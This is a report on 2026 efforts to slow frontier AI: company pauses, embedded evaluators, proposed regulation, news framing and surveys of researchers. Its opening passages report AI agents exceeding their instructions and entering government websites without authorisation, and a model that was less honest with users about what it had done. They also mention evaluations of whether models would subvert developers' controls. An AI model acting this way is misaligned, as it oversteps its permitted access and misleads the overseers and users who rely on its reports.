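OpenAI used the time to isolate risky experiments from the internet and extend its monitoring. If the monitoring system now detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimated that this monitoring added about 20% to the cost of the computing it covered. The Next Web reported that OpenAI would not pass this cost on to customers.

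In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had again exceeded their instructions despite the new safeguards. Some had entered government websites without authorisation, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The company paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On 28 September it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It was more persistent than its predecessor but did worse on alignment tests and was less honest with users about what it had done.

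NPR called this a delay, while PYMNTS, following the *Wall Street Journal*, called it a cancellation. The practical difference was small, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and customers probably waited about a month longer than planned. Still, test results led OpenAI to give up a finished model it could have sold, which is stronger evidence of restraint than any of the letters.

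Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving models' capabilities to working on safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. The company had also fixed over 18,000 internal security problems and was training sensitive models on isolated computers. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei conceded that they would make up for some of the lost time.

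Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is substantial by that measure, but it is short compared with the year or two he had said researchers could put to good use, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November. Freedom Bunker also reports that Anthropic will release no further frontier models to the public until it gets better at detecting misuse.

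Anthropic's other restriction concerns recursive self-improvement. When it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, nobody may use that model for research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it helps to build the next one. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long. The difference is reasonable, since a company that waits alone loses ground to the others, but it also roughly shows how much restraint Anthropic is willing to practise without a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he described the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

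| Company | What its leader said in September | Work it postponed | Models it released in the autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman agreed with Amodei | Some training in August and September; the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
| Anthropic | Amodei called for slower progress | Pretraining of its next model | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| Google | Hassabis praised the essay | None reported | Four Gemini 4 models |

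### Evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic's most precise promise was to admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic has come closer to keeping it. On 15 October it announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had company laptops, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that the six may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand the removal of narrowly defined details. METR may then say publicly that it disagrees with a removal.

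Anthropic has set up three levels of access for evaluators, and METR is the only organisation at the highest. SecureBio, which is checking a chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, is at the lowest and needs permission to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over publication because they feared leaking trade secrets. A source then told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open during the negotiations.

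OpenAI followed on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four organisations involved: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six Apollo staff, for example, will spend four months inside OpenAI, examining whether training has given models any incentive to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice if they did. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information from their two reports, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.

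Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, that the pilot does not provide the "employee-like access" Altman had promised on 12 September. The evaluators get the access that each agreed assessment requires, whereas an employee can look into something odd that nobody had planned to investigate. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz later wrote that Anthropic had also fallen somewhat short of its promise, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide.

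A more basic weakness is that both companies choose who evaluates them. Embedded evaluators can make it possible to verify a slowdown, which was the main reason Amodei gave for starting with them, but they do not slow development by themselves. According to Reuters, companies were promoting this safeguard as a way to develop AI safely without slowing it down.

### Two statements on one day

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, outlined a federal law for frontier companies. The law would require them to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally, or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, and the waiting period would become compulsory.

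Amodei's last principle comes closest to a general speed limit. A company whose model passed a certain level of capability could not continue until its safety measures had improved to match. He left the levels to an expert agency and suggested no figures. He would not cap the computing power that companies may use, and he still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

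He also wrote, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that the first two principles would have much force. The big companies already test their models, and a company could probably write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed Amodei a few hours later with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first of their two proposals was a limit on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. The limit could rise as safety methods improved. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond their understanding. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes Altman as admitting that this was "not a natural position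 for me to be excited about".

The second proposal resembles Amodei's last principle, because companies would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold of capability. OpenAI suggested measuring the thresholds by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A lower score is better, and OpenAI considers it the nearest thing to an IQ for models. It had published its own record on this measure days earlier and asked other companies to do the same. For the first threshold, it wanted the test to be whether people can still monitor the model, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

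A slowdown would be much easier to check if it were based on a number that every company reports rather than on "superintelligence", which the 2025 statement left undefined. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a model can become more dangerous without predicting text much better, for example through reinforcement learning. OpenAI accepted that regulators would need other tests as well.

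Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that Casar wrote that night, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," and repeated his call for a ban. It acknowledged that Amodei's proposal was more detailed and had more explicit limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI.

### Who gains from a slower pace?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called the second essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He argued that only companies with large legal teams could cope with such rules, so the leading companies would end up writing them and shutting everyone else out. He also complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

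Amodei's proposed law would cover only frontier companies, so it would not affect a business like Argil unless it caught up with the leaders. That answers part of the objection, but a newcomer would still become subject to the rules just as it became a serious competitor. A coordinated slowdown would also keep the current leaders ahead. Le Pogam could have quoted the September essay, where Amodei wrote that such a slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

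Other parts of the proposal are harder to explain as self-interest. Companies that want protection from regulation usually ask for one federal law that overrides stricter state laws, but Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas. He also opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause, even when they have complied with the rules. The proposal would also let regulators stop Anthropic's own training runs.

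The timing looks worse, because Amodei published his first essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, reportedly at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Investors can also take a warning that a technology may soon take over the internet as a sign that it is powerful. In November the company raised about $81 billion. But Anthropic announced its training delay eleven days after the shares began trading, which is an odd time for a publicity stunt. The shares, which had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, to $98.85, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Other things may have moved the price that morning, but investors do not seem to have considered a six-week delay a heavy loss.

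OpenAI's behaviour fits the suspicion less well. Altman said in September that the company would not go public in 2026 because "everything happening with safety" made this an "ill-advised moment", according to Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026). OpenAI also says that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Coxon had no product to promote after he resigned. Executives may well gain from some of what they propose and still believe their own warnings. The sums they have given up so far are modest enough to fit either view.

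The biggest risk for a company that slows down is losing ground to one that does not. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google released its fourth Gemini 4 model on 18 November, after Anthropic had put off training its next model. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

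## How do journalists frame researchers' calls for restraint, and what does the framing do to readers?

In July 2026 CNN reported that AI company staff wanted a slowdown, when the staff had asked for the means to arrange one later. The BBC had made a bigger mistake in 2015. These examples show that some headlines were wrong, but they don't show how journalists usually treat calls for restraint, because people tend to remember the bad headlines. Communication researchers have analysed tens of thousands of articles about AI. Most studied AI news in general, where an open letter is one item among product launches, share prices and stories about students cheating. Their work still shows whom reporters listen to and which dangers they mention, but they disagree about whether the press flatters the AI industry or frightens people about it.

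### Before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage from the six months before and the six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They gathered 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, eight American, five British and five Indian. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, although they report a tenfold rise in their abstract.

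They then used software to label the 49,120 sentences about AI with "semantic frames", which are much narrower than news frames. A semantic frame is a stock situation a word brings to mind. "Warn", for instance, implies someone who warns and something to fear. After the launch, the share of warnings roughly tripled, and the share of articles with any danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Sentences about people making statements, and about chief executives and political leaders, also became more common.

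Two people also independently read 400 sentences containing danger-related language. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the launch (35% and 31%) and about two-thirds of the later ones (64% and 67.5%). Much of the increase concerned particular abuses such as fraud, but vague or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, to around 30%.

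The coverage became more worried, but journalists were not necessarily exaggerating more, because there were also more warnings to report. The pause letter came out in the fourth month after the launch, Geoffrey Hinton left Google in the sixth, and the extinction statement appeared a day before the study period ended. Even accurate reports of these events would have made the coverage more worried. The mix of outlets also changed. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the collection dated from before the launch, and the Indian sites had published very little by then, so the articles from before and after the launch came partly from different publications.

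### Who gets to speak

In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) studied who interprets AI in the news. They collected two years of articles, up to 17 November 2022, from one quality newspaper and one tabloid in each of the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Eleven trained coders read the articles, kept the 1,588 that contained a definite view of AI, and recorded who expressed each view.

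Journalists supplied 62.6% of the views, business people 13.4%, scientists 11.5% and politicians 3.2%. Interest groups and ordinary citizens hardly appeared. The most common frame presented AI as progress (35.5%), and the least common was ethics. If reporters treat open letters the same way, the scientists who sign them have much less influence over the story than the reporter who writes it. The choice of outside speakers also matters, because politicians and business people were the most euphoric, and campaigners, citizens and other non-scientists were the most critical.

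*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* covers 18,032 articles published between 2022 and 2024 by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East. The researchers used software to sort the articles into 316 clusters, which they labelled with 24 broad frames. Business and technology frames were the most common in every region. Risk and ethics came next in Europe and North America, while Asian outlets gave more attention to education, practical uses and industry. Of the 1,631 articles mainly about large language models, 45.5% presented the model as something that acts, but only 8.8% as something that thinks.

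João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied coverage of AI in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *de Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, reporters in all three papers did more than promote AI, and they commonly compared it to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. But they treated its arrival as unavoidable and only its course as uncertain. Magalhães thinks this served the interests of the big technology companies, and that newspapers should have given more space to people who want to resist. He seems right to me about restraint. This framing may matter more for calls to pause than an article's tone does, since a reader who believes nobody can stop AI will find a pause pointless, however frightening the article.

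### Which dangers readers hear about

For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos had a language model read 31,252 freely available articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The model found a harm or risk in about 40% of them (12,385) and sorted these into seven categories. Damage to jobs, equality, culture or the environment appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles, 37.3% of the American ones and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Deliberate misuse was most prominent in Australia (38.6%) and least in the United States (31.1%). Failures of AI systems themselves, a category that includes loss of control, were most common in Israel and the United States, but appeared in only about a fifth of articles there.

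American outlets also differed by political leaning.

| Risk | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs, inequality, culture and environment | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Deliberate misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |

Right-leaning and left-leaning outlets often covered very different stories within the same category. Under discrimination, right-leaning outlets complained of an image generator that drew America's founders as people of colour, while left-leaning ones described mortgage software that turned down non-white applicants. On the safety of AI systems, right-leaning outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control, and left-leaning ones on chatbots whose safeguards were easy to break. Allaham and colleagues support the second contrast with examples, not counts. If it holds more widely, a call for a pause based on the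 danger of extinction will sound more familiar to readers of right-leaning outlets than to readers of left-leaning ones.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by the same three researchers, extended the comparison to 27 countries and 42,853 articles. Harm to society came first among six categories, followed by legal and rights-related problems. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. These figures give little support to critics who say that talk of extinction has crowded everything else out of the news, though readers may remember a frightening front page longer than ten routine stories about copyright.

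### Flattery or alarm?

Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, thinks reporters are too kind to the AI industry. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, he cites a 2018 study of British media in which nearly 60% of articles concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. He also cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 studies, most of which described coverage as largely positive, with an emphasis on economics.

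Other researchers have found the opposite. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins examined 671 British headlines from the first five months of 2023 and found that impending danger was the most common theme, appearing in 37% of them. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) falls somewhere in between, reporting that coverage in three leading American dailies was cautious in tone and focused more on everyday uses than on speculation about the future. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors, which fits Nielsen's complaint.

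Much of this disagreement comes from the periods studied. Most of the studies behind Nielsen's argument predate ChatGPT, as do all the articles that Zai and colleagues read, while Roe and Perkins studied the months when the warnings multiplied. The choice of outlets matters too. Ryazanov and colleagues left out paywalled newspapers such as *The New York Times*, which many earlier researchers relied on heavily. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a Swedish study, cites work on generative AI that found American articles more positive than other English-language ones, but mostly because of specialised and local outlets.

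The method of counting can also reverse the result. When Zai and colleagues analysed their articles again with software, it found mainly unfavourable views of AI's progress and economic effects, whereas human coders had found mainly favourable ones. The software also attributed 32.8% of the voices to politicians, ten times the human coders' figure. It could recognise names and gloomy words, but not who was arguing what. An article on how AI might help doctors find tumours, for example, could be classed as unfavourable because it contains many grim words.

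Allaham and colleagues found harm or risk in about 40% of articles, and Ryazanov and colleagues found danger-related language in 44.8% after ChatGPT's release. An earlier study cited in *Setting the AI Agenda* found explicit discussion of risks in 47%. The definitions differ, but with any of these figures, a critic of the industry can point out that most articles mention no danger, and someone in the industry can point out that nearly half do.

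Reporters can follow the industry and alarm people at the same time. When Nielsen's sources did their counts, a company announcement was nearly always good news for the company. Since 2023, however, the heads of AI companies have issued some of the most frightening warnings, so a journalist who led with Dario Amodei's essay in September 2026 was both following the industry and alarming readers.

### Closer to the letters

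For *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (2025), Andrea Horváthová, then a master's student at the London School of Economics, collected 196 articles from 33 British newspapers that mentioned AI as a threat to humanity in the six months after ChatGPT's launch, most of them only in passing. She then chose five for close reading, including one focused on the extinction statement and two that discussed the pause letter.

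The writers of these five articles said very little about how AI might cause a catastrophe. They typically quoted an influential person on the danger and then changed the subject. A long *Daily Mail* feature used words such as "sinister" and "monstrous", and cited the pause letter's "tech world luminaries" among its reasons for alarm. *The Independent* reported the extinction statement largely through quotations from prominent signatories, several of whom ran AI companies, and did not question their motives. A *Guardian* columnist mentioned the pause letter but dismissed the fear of extinction as a distraction, and argued that it works as advertising for the companies.

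Five hand-picked articles can't establish what the British press did in general, and Horváthová says she began the project as an opponent of talk about distant apocalypse. But her main observation is easy to check against other stories, and the omission she identifies is important because readers can hardly judge whether a six-month pause would help if they haven't been told what it is supposed to prevent.

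### A way to check a story

The large studies share a limitation that matters here. Researchers compared articles with one another, not with the documents that the articles described, so they could measure alarm but not accuracy. A reader who has both the letter and the news story can make that comparison by asking five questions:

1. What does the text ask for, and from whom?
2. What does the headline say it asks for?
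3. Whom does the reporter quote, and did any of them write or sign the text?
4. Which risk comes first in the story?
5. Does the story name a remedy, and is it the one in the text?

The table applies these questions to one prominent story about each of four texts.

| Text and story | What the text asked for | What the headline said | Sources quoted | Leading risk | Remedy in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
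| 2009 panel report; Markoff's story in *The New York Times*, published before it | More research, vigilance and outreach | No request, only that scientists were worried | Panel members and Paul Berg | Machines outsmarting people | Possible limits on research |
| January 2015 letter; BBC | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | Experts had pledged to rein in research | The letter, and an old interview with Stephen Hawking | "Rampant AI" | Research to make AI beneficial |
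| 2023 letter; Kahn in *Fortune* | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | A six-month ban, with Musk and Wozniak named first | The letter and several critics | Loss of control | The pause |
| July 2026 letter; CNN | Tools that would make it possible to slow automated AI development | Staff were calling for a slowdown | The letter | Safety measures falling behind | A slowdown, then the tools |

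The *Fortune* headline is the closest to the text it reports on, and the 2023 letter is the only one of the four with a request short enough to fit in a headline. A clear request helps but doesn't guarantee accurate reporting, since *WIRED* described the same request as a pause on ChatGPT. In 2015 and 2026, readers had to read past the headline to find the correct remedy in the article.

These are well-known examples, not a representative sample, so they can't show how often headlines go wrong. Measuring that would require collecting every story about a letter and having at least two people code each one separately. Zai and colleagues put their coders through three rounds of test coding before trusting the results.

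### How stories go wrong

Editors need headlines that people will click on, and "people are naturally inclined to engage more with threatening news," as the science writer Matthew Hutson says in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. Editors usually write the headline, and they work from the reporter's article, not from the document it covers. This helps explain why so many of the articles are better than their headlines. The headline on Nolan's careful report in July 2026, for instance, referred to "an AI slowdown plan". MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quoted the request for tools word for word, but its headline left the tools out.

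Habit probably explains misleading coverage better than haste does. SiliconANGLE published an accurate headline on the day the July letter came out, and CNN published an inaccurate one a day later. Reporters know that readers recognise Elon Musk, and picture editors know that readers recognise the Terminator, so both appear in stories that have little to do with either.

The people who write the letters cause some of the trouble themselves. A loosely worded letter attracts more signatures, but a reporter who asks the signatories what they want may get several incompatible answers, as in July 2026. When meetings are closed, reporters who were not there have to rely on whoever will talk, or on old quotations.

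Some organisers have also encouraged the alarm, or the interest in celebrities, that others complain about. The organisers' press release for the extinction statement had a stronger headline than the statement itself, and *The Independent* went a little further with "AI same risk as nuclear wars, experts warn". The press release for the 2025 statement on superintelligence, in the Future of Life Institute's *Media room*, lists Steve Bannon, two actors and a former president of Ireland among the first signatories, so journalists who focused on the famous names were repeating its emphasis.

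Writers who sympathize with calls for restraint exaggerate too. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, an article about public support for slowing AI, says that over 33,700 "experts" signed the pause letter. Anyone could sign it on a web page, and many of the signatories were not experts in AI.

### What readers take away

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to make people more aware of threats to humanity, tested the effect of such coverage in April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter. It recruited 350 Americans online in seven groups of 50. Each group answered questions before and after reading or watching one news item about the dangers of AI. The items were a CNN interview with Stuart Russell, a CNBC interview with Gary Marcus, an *Economist* item, two essays from *Time* and two reports from Fox News.

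According to the Existential Risk Observatory, every group became more concerned, by an average of 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The Fox News items had the smallest effect, and their viewers and readers also trusted the source least. In the Observatory's *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium*, the share who said AI laboratories should stop training systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months rose from 24% before seeing the item to 39% afterwards. Support for a government moratorium, if the laboratories did not act quickly, rose from 22% to 35%.

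These changes are large, but the design makes them hard to interpret. The Observatory describes no control group that read about something else, so some people may have changed their answers because they guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. Support afterwards was highest, at 54%, in the groups given the CNN and CNBC interviews, in which an expert argued for the pause. Those groups heard a case for the policy rather than a slanted news report about it. One commenter pointed out that people recruited through this website tend to be educated and liberal, and that the Observatory had not adjusted for this. The two write-ups also give different numbers of participants (the one on the pause gives 300), and nobody asked the participants again a month later.

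In a newer experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) separated the content of an article from its style. They analysed answers from 815 Americans who had each read several pages about AI. Most read neutral explanations that either did or did not describe the software in human terms, for example as something that thinks. This wording made little or no difference to their opinions. The result is mildly reassuring about headlines in which machines "outsmart" people, although they tested only a single reading.

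Another 97 participants read several pages of extracts from three articles that warned of catastrophe. Afterwards, they had a distinctly worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make it safe. Their views on who is responsible for harm, and on whether AI will replace human workers, hardly changed. It was unclear whether the extracts changed their views on the risk of people losing control of AI, which is the main fear behind most calls for a pause. This part of the experiment only compared participants' views before and after reading, without a separate control group.

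Both experiments measured opinions within minutes, and an effect on the wider public is much harder to find. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) calls the extinction statement the most successful of the warnings at winning attention, but finds little strong evidence that the publicity made people more interested in regulating AI. It suggests this is because extinction may be a poor subject for mobilising people. When the Observatory asked what might cause human extinction in the next century, the share of participants who named AI unprompted did rise, from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% of a new group in April 2023. ChatGPT was only weeks old at the first survey. By the second, it was widely known, the pause letter had come out and the press had covered AI heavily, so nobody can say which of these caused the rise.

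### Do people want a pause?

The answer depends heavily on how a pollster asks. The table gives each question in substance, along with the organisation behind it.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023, before participants saw any news item | Should AI laboratories pause training of systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months? | 24% yes; 61% yes or maybe |
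| AI Policy Institute, August 2023 | Should AI development and use slow down? | 72% in favour |

The Observatory let people answer "maybe", and 37% did. Anyone can report strong support by adding these people to the 24%, or weak support by leaving them out.

The higher figure, 72%, comes from the vaguer question. AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023) reports a survey that the polling company YouGov carried out for the institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. Slowing down is easier to support than stopping, particularly when the question leaves out duration and downsides. A politician who took this figure as support for the six-month pause would be exaggerating much as CNN did in 2026, by turning a wish for a slower pace into a demand for a halt.

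## Have these initiatives changed what AI researchers consider acceptable?

Staff at the leading AI companies now expect one another to test a powerful model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and they criticise rivals who don't. But few researchers, in companies or universities, think it is wrong in itself to build more powerful models. It is also hard to show that letters and pledges caused the change in attitudes to testing.

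### What a changed norm would look like

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose account of norms many social scientists use, distinguishes norms from habits and private convictions. Carrying an umbrella in the rain is a habit, because people do it whatever their neighbours do. People follow the norm of queuing partly because they see others waiting and partly because they know others would object if they pushed in. Someone may therefore approve of a rule but still ignore it if nobody else seems to follow it.

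This gives three tests of whether a norm among AI researchers has changed:

1. Do they act differently, for example by refusing a project or holding back a model they could release?
2. Do they expect colleagues and rivals to do the same?
3. Do they disapprove of people who don't, in a way that those people would notice?

Signing a letter passes none of these tests, because signatories can continue the same work afterwards. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that some critics of the 2023 letters made this point about the company heads who signed, who had the power to pause the work themselves. A long list of names also does not show what the signatories expect of each other. Many who signed the pause letter told Struckman and Kupiec that they had little hope of a pause. Researchers who declined to sign do not seem to have suffered for it.

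Signatures can still help a norm form, because people often misjudge what their colleagues think. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed 327 researchers in language technology about their own opinions and their guesses of the field's opinions. They greatly overestimated how many colleagues believed that larger models and more data would solve the field's practical problems. They were more accurate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They knew the field was split on whether AGI should be an important concern, and 58% agreed that it should.

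Signing public statements probably did change one norm, though it concerned what researchers could say. A report on the future of the field by AAAI (2025), the society behind the 2009 panel, describes how AI researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future after several periods of over-promising and lost funding. The report's chapter on ethics and safety says that leading academics "bucked that norm" when they signed statements such as the pause letter. Stuart Russell, who co-chaired that chapter, had advised on the letter, so he was not a neutral observer. But the description fits the 2009 panel, whose members had wanted to reassure outsiders that radical outcomes were unlikely.

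### What researchers tell pollsters

The least encouraging result for supporters of a pause comes from the same AAAI report. The society's staff surveyed its community, and 475 people answered. About a fifth were students, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70% opposed halting work aimed at AGI until researchers have a way to fully control such systems, and that 82% wanted public control over any AGI that private companies build.

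The 70% may overstate opposition to a halt. It is probably a share of fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which subjects to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, for example, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, the majority also included people who thought a halt would be unenforceable, and who might support one that could be enforced. In the same survey, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

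Other pollsters have asked researchers about speed without mentioning a complete halt.

| When | Who answered | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 2,778 authors of papers at leading AI venues | Which pace of progress over five years would make you most optimistic for humanity? | 35% slower, 27% current, 39% faster |
| June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | Should AI be developed as quickly as possible? | About 40% no, 29% yes |
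| Published March 2025 | Up to 475 people in the AAAI community | Should AGI research halt until people can fully control such systems? | 70% opposed |
| October 2026 | 103 authors of AI papers | What should happen to the pace of frontier AI? | 39.2% slow it, 15.7% pause it, 25.5% keep it |

The 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. Katja Grace, the first author, had earlier written the study of the 1975 Asilomar meeting. They asked respondents to assume that "any change in speed affects all projects equally." Respondents therefore didn't have to worry about a rival getting ahead, the usual reason for not slowing down, but they were still about evenly divided. Only 5% wanted progress to be much slower.

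For the 2024 survey in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 authors. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who began the questionnaire, but the answers they analysed came from about 4% of those invited. Tech Brew (2025) reported the survey's result on the speed of AI development. This result is weaker evidence that researchers want a slowdown than it looks, because someone who rejects developing AI "as quickly as possible" can still be content with the present pace.

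The most recent poll suggests that opinion has moved, but the four polls can't establish a trend because their wording and recruitment differed each time. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. In total, 55% wanted either to slow down or to pause temporarily. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) likewise gave as its headline finding that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. Even if Cybernews had drawn its respondents at random, the true figure could easily have been anywhere from 45% to 65%. Cybernews also conducted the poll within a month of Amodei's first essay, when slowing down was widely discussed in the news.

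Pollsters also disagree about how worried researchers are. In 2023, 38% of Grace and colleagues' respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, if machines come to outperform people at every task. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president who also sat on the 2009 panel, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking for such a probability promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. O'Donovan and colleagues make a similar criticism. When they asked people to write down their biggest worry about AI in their own words, only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% who named malicious use and 9% who named misinformation.

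These results are more compatible than the dispute suggests. A researcher who sees a one in ten chance of disaster in several decades may still worry most about fake videos before the next election. Grace and colleagues also gave randomly chosen groups different questions about extinction, and the share giving it more than a 10% chance ranged only from 41% to 51%. The wording of a single question is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though every version mentioned extinction. Researchers can also worry about a danger without thinking that their colleagues should stop their work.

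The best evidence of change over time is a survey question that Grace and her colleagues have repeated since 2016, on whether society should give more priority to AI safety research. The share who said yes rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Nearly all of this increase had happened by the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT and the pause letter. Between the last two surveys, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes fell from 48% to 38%. Any effect of the 2023 letters on researchers' opinions did not show in these answers a few months later. The earlier rise followed the 2015 letter on research priorities and the 2017 principles, but also six years of rapid progress in AI.

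Researchers hold firmer opinions about military work. A 2019 survey of 524 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences found overwhelming opposition to colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but much less to other military uses, especially logistics. The opposition to weapons work is close to a norm, since it concerns what other researchers should do. But the survey took place years before the big AI companies signed their Pentagon contracts, and most of the work under those contracts falls between logistics and autonomous weapons.

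Most respondents in the larger surveys work at universities, so those surveys are weak evidence of what company staff think. A smaller study, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), asked 51 experts from companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices that AI companies might adopt. One was to pause training if a model showed sufficiently dangerous abilities. On average, 85.2% agreed with each practice. Agreement reached 98% for five of them, including testing for dangerous capabilities and audits by outsiders, according to GovAI's *New Survey*. Experts from companies agreed slightly more on average than the others. However, the respondents already worked on such questions, and their agreement doesn't show that companies will adopt the practices.

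Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for the other study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Company staff, who were closest to the work, were less sceptical than university researchers that automation would lead to explosive growth.

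### Promises to stop

Companies have written some of these opinions into rules. In a safety framework, a company lists dangerous abilities that a future model might have, explains how it will test for them, and says which safeguards it must have ready before it goes further. If a model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, for instance, the company might have to protect the model against theft and block requests for such help before release.

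Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Twelve companies had published a framework by the end of 2025.

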